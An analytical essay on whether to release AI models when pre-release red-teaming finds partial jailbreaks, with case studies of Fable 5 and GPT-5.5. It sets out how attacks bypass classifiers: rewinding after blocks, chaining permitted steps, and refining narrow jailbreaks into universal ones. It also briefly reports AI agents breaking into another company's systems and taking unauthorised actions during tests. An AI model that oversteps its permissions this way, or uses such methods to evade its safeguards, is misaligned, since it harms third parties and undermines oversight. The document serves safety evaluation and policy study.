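# Launch decisions when pre-release testing finds incomplete attacks on an AI model's safeguards

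## Incomplete attacks and the launch decision

An incomplete attack defeats part of a defence but does not yet give the attacker the full harmful result. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can help with many tasks, a few of which its developer wants to block for the public, such as writing ransomware or growing a dangerous virus. The developer therefore puts defences around the model and, shortly before release, asks skilled people to try to break them. Often these testers succeed only in part. They get an occasional forbidden answer, or find a trick that works for a few steps and then stalls. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model anyway.

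Suppose a company, Lantern, sells a general-purpose assistant that may discuss anything except how stage illusions work. Lantern fears that a magician will use the model to copy a rival's touring show. Copying a show takes twelve linked steps, from working out the secret of each illusion to drawing the apparatus and rehearsing the timing. Theatre historians and stage carpenters ask about the same things for good reasons.

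### Safeguards in layers

Safeguards are all the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Lantern uses refusal training, which teaches the model to decline when someone asks how the levitation works. It also runs a classifier, a separate automated system that reads the conversation and blocks what looks dangerous, even when the model would have answered. Account monitoring is slower, with staff and software reviewing a customer's requests over several days and banning anyone who is plainly assembling a show. Access limits determine who gets which version of the model, so that a vetted historian can use a less restricted one.

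Real systems are more elaborate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content and passes what it flags to a slower model, which reasons about the kind of threat and blocks high-risk responses. In riskier settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic for cyber misuse, and a trained language model reviews whatever seems suspicious. If a request is blocked, an older, weaker model answers it on most interfaces.

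Engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail independently, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers. An attack can completely defeat one layer and still be stopped by another.

A developer can choose whether a classifier errs more by blocking harmless requests or by allowing dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it is harder for a dangerous one to get through. Lantern, for example, might block questions about the history of trapdoors. An attack that extracts only that history has technically beaten the classifier, but it gives magicians no reason to worry.

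*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a category called maintenance safeguards, which keep the other defences effective over time. Lantern's readiness to retrain its classifier after launch is one of these, and it will matter a good deal when testing has found an incomplete attack.

### How testers attack the safeguards

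A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak unblocks only one dangerous task, so Lantern's rival would learn only the levitation. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks most or all dangerous tasks in a domain, so the rival would learn the whole repertoire.

"Most" has no natural cutoff, so testers choose one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's classifiers, red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would work on all eight target questions, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. By that measure, the testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.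 A method that opened six of eight illusions at Lantern would fall just short of both thresholds but would still be very useful to the rival.

Red-teaming means testing a defence by having skilled people or programs attack it. Developers do much of it in-house, where the attackers can see things that outsiders cannot. OpenAI's testers read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of their automated search used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for the target model alone. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards. It can attack Fable 5 for up to 400 turns and roll the conversation back when a classifier blocks it.

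Bug bounties pay members of the public for jailbreaks. They produce many varied attacks, but often under awkward conditions. Entrants in Anthropic's 2026 bounty had no programming access to the model and could not rewind the conversation after a block. Contractors get more time and a list of tasks. OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations for Astra. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. Lantern learns nothing from a failed attempt to make its model explain an illusion that it could not have explained anyway.

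Government institutes have national security expertise, and developers have given them unusually deep access. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it shared safeguard prototypes, unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

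None of these testers expects to find an unbreakable model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. Times also varied within a single model, which could take five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful topics. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", but it indicates how much effort an attack takes as well as whether one exists. This is the reason to keep an attack trajectory, the record of how far an attack has got against the effort put into it.

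### Ways in which an attack can be incomplete

Attacks stop short in at least six ways, and a single attack may show several at once.

1. It works on few tasks. Lantern learns that the rival will probably need a new trick for each illusion, which is slow. It does not learn how the method would do on illusions nobody tried, and a narrow attack can be quite enough if it opens the one task that everything else depends on. OpenAI gives priority to reusable attacks on Astra, but it also keeps track of task-specific ones that enable an important step towards severe harm.

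2. It works for one answer but not for a long chain of actions. UK AISI reached roughly this point with Fable 5 before launch. How reassuring the gap is depends on the domain. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips through, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. In cybersecurity it warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful. If the rival can collect twelve answers in twelve fresh conversations and join them by hand, the model's failure to run the chain by itself protects very little.

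3. It works unreliably. Say that each of the twelve steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others. A rival who must start again after every block will get through all twelve about once in 4,096 attempts. A rival who can return to the last good step and retry needs about 24 tries in total. The weakness is the same in both cases, so a bare success rate tells Lantern little until it knows whether attackers can rewind, how soon it would ban them, and whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

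4. It takes rare skill or many days. This tells Lantern who could find the attack first. It says much less about who could use it afterwards, because the finder pays the cost once and everyone else can copy. (The ten-minute break in Davies's talk was so quick because the team already knew a public attack.) Skill is also becoming easier to automate: the government testers working with Anthropic built a system that started from a less effective jailbreak and refined it into a universal one.

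5. It needs access that the attacker may lack. Here Lantern should ask whether the tester needed the access to find the attack or needs it to run the attack. If live classifier scores only guided the search, the finished prompt may work for anyone with an account. If the attack depends on reading the scores every time, outsiders are stuck unless they find a substitute. Restricted testing misleads in the other direction. A bounty entrant who cannot rewind is weaker than a real attacker, and that entrant's failure is weaker evidence than it looks.

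6. The testers tried it on something other than the launch configuration, the exact model and safeguards that the public will receive. Safeguards change until the last days, and testers often work on a stand-in. An attack on last month's classifier may be dead, or may need only some adjustment; one contractor spent five days carrying an attack over to the safeguards that Fable 5 launched with. Failures transfer no better than successes. Anthropic's public bounty ran on a different model with nearly the same defences, and the company itself listed the difference among its reasons for caution.

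All six gaps describe the attack and leave out uplift, which is how much the model helps an attacker beyond the tools already available. If every library stocks a book that explains the levitation, the rival gains nothing from even a flawless jailbreak for it. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common severity scale in 2026, partly so that developers and governments could weigh such considerations in the same terms.

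### The choices open to a developer

With an unfinished attack in hand, a developer has four broad choices:

- launch as planned;
- launch with stricter blocking or more limited access;
- delay for more testing;
- withhold the model.

A developer can take the finding into account and still launch as planned. UK AISI's procedure for evaluating safeguards ends with a decision on whether the evidence and a plan for regular reassessment are together sufficient. The written justification is in effect a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A credible promise to repair the classifier within hours can be part of that argument if the damage in those hours is tolerable.

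Stricter blocking and limited access usually go together. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the largest safety margin Anthropic had yet used, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed the same pattern in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models.

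OpenAI delayed the release of Astra. In August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed development and expanded its testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks, partly because OpenAI had paused work after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. When OpenAI launched Astra, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The case shows that a leading developer can delay a release, but Astra was delayed because of its capabilities and a security incident, so the case offers little evidence about which red-teaming results should lead to a delay. Delaying a launch is worthwhile only if the extra testing could change the decision.

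The clearest example of a developer withholding a model is Claude Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Selected partners could still use it, and about two months later Anthropic made a model of similar ability generally available with new safeguards.

### Two ways to be wrong

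If a developer releases a model whose safeguards soon fail, much of the harm falls on people who never used the model and had no say in its release, such as a magician whose show appears in another theatre or a hospital whose records an attacker has encrypted. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can patch the safeguards or switch the model off, but it cannot recall what attackers have already extracted. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can do neither, because anyone can run their own copy and remove the safeguards.

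A developer can also make the mistake of holding back a useful model over a weakness that never develops into a complete attack. That harms users and everyone their work would have protected. Stricter blocking harms the same people less, but does so every day. For example, one set of tasks asks defenders to write a test exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

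Governments can make the same mistake. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's blocks. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until July 1. Its own tests later showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though the government did lift the order. The fix, a new classifier, stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also noted.

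Launching a model whose safeguards then fail is an easier mistake to notice than holding a model back unnecessarily, because the failure has victims and a date. If Lantern holds its model back and nobody ever completes the attack, it cannot easily tell whether it prevented a theft or gave up a season's sales for nothing. The historians who would have used the model will probably never hear that there was a decision to make.

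## Claude Fable 5, launched while testers were still making progress

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, while red-teamers at UK AISI were partway through an attack on its cybersecurity safeguards. The system card released with the model included the institute's interim findings, which showed how far the attack had got. Three days later, the US government forced Fable 5 offline over a different finding, which was less serious on the public evidence.

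Without its safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is very good at hacking. In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests, managed 8.8%. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests. That conclusion holds only while attackers cannot get round the classifiers, and UK AISI tested whether they could.

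### UK AISI's unfinished attack

UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the safeguards, so its results apply directly to the public release. Its red-teamers used manual and automated methods, and cybersecurity experts also probed the model. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive cybersecurity, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They spent about two more days extending it to agentic work, in which the model carries out a task itself by running commands and reading the results. The jailbreak then sometimes got the model through several malicious steps in a row, but not reliably through a complete long task. The institute told Anthropic that it was working on changes that might fix this, and it was still testing on release day.

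The order in which the attack advanced fits how Anthropic built the defence. The company had weighted its classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks because it believed these make widespread abuse possible. Long tasks also produce more text for the classifiers to check. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on 410 runs of a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407, but only after 27 turns on average. This is some evidence that the last stretch of UK AISI's attack was harder than the first, and that the institute had not simply run out of time. The evidence is not strong, because the attack had gone from single answers to several steps in about two days.

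UK AISI warned that the time and effort it reported were not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness and should not be compared directly with its results on other models. The testing window was short, and the institute had to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks, a setting that was new to it. The gap between the two days for Fable 5 and the seven hours that Davies reported for an earlier model therefore does not show that Fable 5 was several times stronger. Some of the two days went into building tools. A team that already had those tools would presumably have been faster, and UK AISI will have them for its next test.

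### The other tests

The largest test by volume was a public bug bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. By June 5 it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. Entrants could write their own standing instructions for the model and use other AI models, as long as the target model did the key intellectual work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two entries each succeeded on one task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones, which defenders also have reason to do, and both jailbreaks had to be tailored to the specific question.

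The public bounty, though, tested Opus 4.8, with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a closely related probe. A private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions, a fiftieth of the public bounty's total, succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that its verification requirements and the bounty's short run had kept the number down. It also found the contest so hard on participants that it switched to paying them by the hour to keep them engaged.

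Anthropic's automated attacker, which can rewind after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each under its default safeguards. This is the best comparative evidence in the system card because Anthropic used the same attacker and benchmark for each model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic describing the tasks as mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic used this to play down the remaining 5%, and added that it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. But if success on simple tasks is weak evidence of danger, the fall from 57% to 5% is also weaker evidence of protection against serious attacks than it seems.

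Among the contractors, Trajectory Labs got furthest. With a single strategy, it made Opus 4.8 exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. This attack took five days to carry over to the launch configuration. Trajectory Labs also broke several simpler tasks, with methods that did not transfer to others. It spent about five days on a published attack method, which produced some single answers and limited progress on agentic work, but no universal jailbreak. Much like UK AISI, it got single answers and then slowed down on long tasks.

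10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. Its testers noticed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, as well as to risky keywords. Another contractor, ALICE, could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks, though it found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

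Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, tested the launch version with harmful single-turn requests, both on their own and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI got answers to the same kind of request within hours, despite the same safeguards, because it developed its own jailbreak. A 0% score against old attacks is therefore very little indication of what a skilled team can do with a new one.

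### Anthropic's argument for launching

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully after the launch, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of June 12. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It therefore accepted that some narrow jailbreaks would exist, but aimed to ensure that they would give an attacker little, that universal ones would be very expensive to produce, and that monitoring would catch successful attacks quickly. Anthropic had also begun keeping customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate such attacks, a change that it said had real drawbacks with customers. Thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, and the company concluded that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market.

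In the system card, Anthropic had roughly quantified "very expensive" by saying it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also promised to update them quickly if a public universal jailbreak appeared.

Whether UK AISI's result met this expectation depends on what "surviving" means. The safeguards failed within hours if it means that nobody gets a forbidden answer, but Anthropic evidently meant something weaker, since it had always expected some narrow jailbreaks. If it means that nobody gets reliable help with long tasks, the safeguards had survived UK AISI's attacks, which had lasted between two and three days. That barely counts as "several", and the attackers were still making progress. UK AISI was the team best placed to test the expectation, but it had not had enough time to do so by release day. Another week would probably have been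 informative.

Anthropic also claimed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. According to UK AISI, its own work cannot support this claim. The automated attacker's results support it for simple tasks, and the unnamed partner's results support it for known attacks.

The promise to respond to a *public* universal jailbreak does not cover one that is kept secret. A criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic would then have to detect it through monitoring. The tests in the card's robustness section measured how well the safeguards blocked requests, but not how soon Anthropic would detect an attacker who got past them.

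The phrase "no universal jailbreak" also obscures the fact that UK AISI's first jailbreak was fairly broad. It worked on questions from more than one area of offensive hacking. It did not count as universal because Anthropic's definition concerns tasks, and the tasks in its test set required the model to act as well as answer. A reader who saw only the launch announcement might not have learned of this jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, which was based on a draft, noted that the company reported no universal jailbreaks and did not specify whether testers had found partial ones, though the system card did.

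Speed mattered to Anthropic. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the system card's introduction that it had put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". An executive made a similar point in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The company said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, while the rest fell back at some point to the older model. Anthropic in effect accepted more wrongly blocked requests, which it could reduce later, in order to launch earlier. This was more careful than loosening the classifiers would have been.

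The launch was a defensible risk, but the evidence for it was weaker than thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak would suggest. This is because testers spent many of those hours attacking a stand-in for the real safeguards, and one of the few teams that had the real ones was still making progress.

### Two disputed jailbreaks

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak had to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack, and that this one did not qualify. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible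 with nearly every language model, and that the separate classifiers were still working. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the opposite view. His two sentences on the subject, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), said that the restriction "was bypassed within days" but did not discuss how useful the answers were.

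Much of this disagreement is about the word "jailbreak." Refusal training is a safeguard, so a method that defeats it is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if it is an incomplete attack on the system as a whole. Anthropic was using the word for an attack that had already succeeded in doing something dangerous. By June 30 it had adopted the broader usage. In its post on the model's return, Anthropic described jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, sorted them into minor, narrow but harmful, and universal, and placed all those reported for Fable 5 so far in the minor group. Sorting jailbreaks by severity is better because the two sides can agree that a safeguard failed and then discuss how much it matters. But it is hard to see how UK AISI's jailbreak, which the post did not discuss, belongs in the minor group, since it had sometimes carried the model through several malicious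 steps.

The second dispute had much larger consequences. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to give cybersecurity help it was supposed to withhold, and promptly told Anthropic. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

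Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, to review Amazon's report. She told *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Fable 5 had refused one request about deliberately insecure code and then complied with a differently worded one. She said the researchers then did further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, called this "the model working as intended" for defence.

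Anthropic's description of the technique's results changed slightly. On June 12, Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Defenders write such code too, and weaker models could reproduce it, but it is closer to an attack than what Anthropic first described.

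This evidence suggests that Amazon had reached the safety margin, the equivalent of the history of trapdoors at Lantern. On June 11, nobody could be sure whether the same approach would get beyond that margin.

### The export controls

That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, Herrera and Nolan reported. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

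Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things, and left the models up.

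At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

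Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than a jailbreak. It warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would end up in the hands of military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

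Anthropic had already been giving Mythos to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the company added about 50 names to a list of recipients that the government had already approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

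In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

Some of these reasons are stronger than the jailbreak. If government systems needed another month of repairs, a month's delay would have had some value whatever testers had found. But this is an argument about the model's abilities and who may use them, and the time to make it was before June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

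Most security experts who commented thought the order was disproportionate. Moussouris told Axios that it was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that defenders need every AI model to be able to help them in exactly this way. She found the bypass easy, as Fortune (2026) noted, but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In her post, she urged the government to lift the controls, arguing that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Freifeld reported for Reuters that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick opposing the controls.

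Anthropic's main objection was that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were asking for guardrails that nobody can bypass, and the objection is a good reply to that demand. It is a weaker reply to the demand to repair the flaw or pause. Anthropic retrained its classifier in less than three weeks, and a short voluntary pause on June 12 might have harmed the company and its users less than the order did.

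Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter did not require one. Several lawmakers at the hearing disliked the idea of making policy through private letters to single companies.

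### The return of Fable 5

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This order is easier to explain if the government was worried about who could get hold of the model, and not only about the weakness of Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 users hardly need a jailbreak.

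The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 was available again the next day with the retrained classifier. Anthropic wrote that Amazon's technique still works in a small fraction of cases, but that the information the model gives in those cases may be too limited to help an attacker.

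Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old ones, its view is hard to reconcile with the testimony in which Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. The two could be consistent if the assessment that mattered was of the model and not of its safeguards. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, as the Center for AI Safety noted that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

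The repair wrongly blocked requests from ordinary users. Within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5's performance had degraded, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The classifier may explain some of these complaints, but the complaints alone cannot establish that.

By September Anthropic had loosened its restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic now also permits the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, usually done without the source code, because attackers do this more than defenders. So within three months of the order, much of what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5 was permitted in its successor. Anthropic set the restrictions on both models, so the change doesn't independently prove that the June finding was harmless,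 but it fits the company's account that the bypass had only reached the margin.

### What became of UK AISI's attack

Anthropic did not report an outcome for the attack in its June 30 post or in the robustness section of the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

On June 30 Anthropic stated that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the model had been offline since June 12, and the licence requirement, as worded, covered British testers like any other foreign person, so little testing may have taken place in those weeks. In September the company said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1. On the severity scale it published after the June episode, that label applies to jailbreaks that are universal, easy to obtain and easy to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that took government experts a week of specialised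 work would not be easy to obtain, so the September statement would still be true even if UK AISI had completed its attack.

The September card gives other evidence about Fable 5.1. Anthropic revised its automated attacker's task set, reran the attacker on both models and found them comparably robust. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got useful answers on two, both dual-use. On 24 files with known vulnerabilities, it got the model to identify flaws but not to produce a working exploit.

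Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit that used Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and counted one as permitted patching. In the other ten, the model was never shown the target or the overall aim, and it did pieces of work that the policy allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps, and the other six did not.

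Anthropic wrote that it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided. In June it had tested the equivalent claim about Amazon's finding by running other models on the same flaws. The card reports no such test for these four exploits, only the expectation. The missing test matters because the exploits are finished, even if Fable 5.1 did not finish them.

UK AISI contributed no result to those robustness tests, although Anthropic had written in June that it would continue to work with the institute on its cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern in the British government. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents, mostly running on Mythos 5, took 19 unauthorised actions during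 its cyber tests, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. These events may partly explain the decision, but Ticong reported no reason from either side. The Cabinet Office would say only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others. Fable 5.1, which runs on the same model as Mythos 5.1, was already on sale by then.

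## GPT-5.5 and its successors, a complete attack and an unverified fix

UK AISI completed an attack on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released the model in April 2026, but it was unclear whether OpenAI's fix worked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, and it kept working in agentic tasks over many turns, where the attack on Fable 5 became unreliable. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because of a "configuration issue" in the version OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI launched the model without that check.

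The jailbreak would have been useful to an attacker because GPT-5.5 was so capable. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI had found in its own tests that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models at hacking, although no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

OpenAI did not explain in the card what was wrong with the configuration, or why it could not get a corrected version to UK AISI before release. Unwillingness to share seems an unlikely reason. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the internal monitor's reasoning. It also turned off individual defences so testers could probe the others. Replaying the finished attack against a working copy of the new safeguards should have taken less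 than the six hours it took to build the attack. Trying to adapt the attack would have taken longer, but would have been the more useful test.

### What OpenAI relied on instead

The most direct evidence came from other red-teaming, in which outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards, including on longer agentic tasks. OpenAI used their results to compare successive versions, and later versions better resisted strategies that had worked before. The launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns".

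That sentence is narrower than it may appear. OpenAI described UK AISI's test separately, and its account of cyber testing includes no statement that the launch configuration blocked UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI probably tried to block it, but the only public evidence that it succeeded is that it made "several updates" after learning of the jailbreak.

OpenAI also uses the monitor that reads conversations to stop ordinary users from chaining exploits or running large-scale agentic searches for vulnerabilities. These uses are open only to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for users whose identity OpenAI has verified. Strict blocking hinders defenders less because they can get the help they need through the programme. But the restriction does little against jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak has to get past the monitor that enforces it.

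Account enforcement may work better against an unknown attack, because reviewers can notice a customer steadily assembling an intrusion even if they don't recognise the jailbreak. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI may then restrict or ban them. But the monitoring systems also supply the signals for that review, so a jailbreak that hides an attack from the monitor may hide it from the reviewers too. OpenAI called account enforcement "a coarse tool" and gave no figures in the card for how many attackers it catches or how soon.

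OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks, which is the standard in the company's Preparedness Framework. The group had a fuller report than the public did, which may have included a replay of UK AISI's jailbreak. But its finding is a judgement about the other evidence, and outsiders cannot check how much weight the group gave to the fix being unverified.

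### What blocking known attacks can show

Suppose a tester gets Lantern's assistant to explain all twelve illusions by the same trick. Lantern retrains its classifier on the transcripts until the trick stops working, then reports that it blocks 100% of known attacks. This result is useful because repairs sometimes fail or never reach the live system. But Lantern kept working until it got that result, so the 100% mostly confirms that it installed the repair. The classifier may have learned to recognise stage secrets in general or only the tester's wording, and replaying the transcripts would give the same result either way. Fable 5 had a perfect score against publicly known jailbreaks but did not stop UK AISI's new one.

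The overlap between different testers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of jailbreaks, including those not yet found. If two teams each find ten jailbreaks of Lantern's assistant and five are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Both estimates are probably too low, because the method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, and the ones both teams missed are likely to be harder. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 campaigns gives neither the number of jailbreaks nor the overlap, so outsiders cannot make this estimate.

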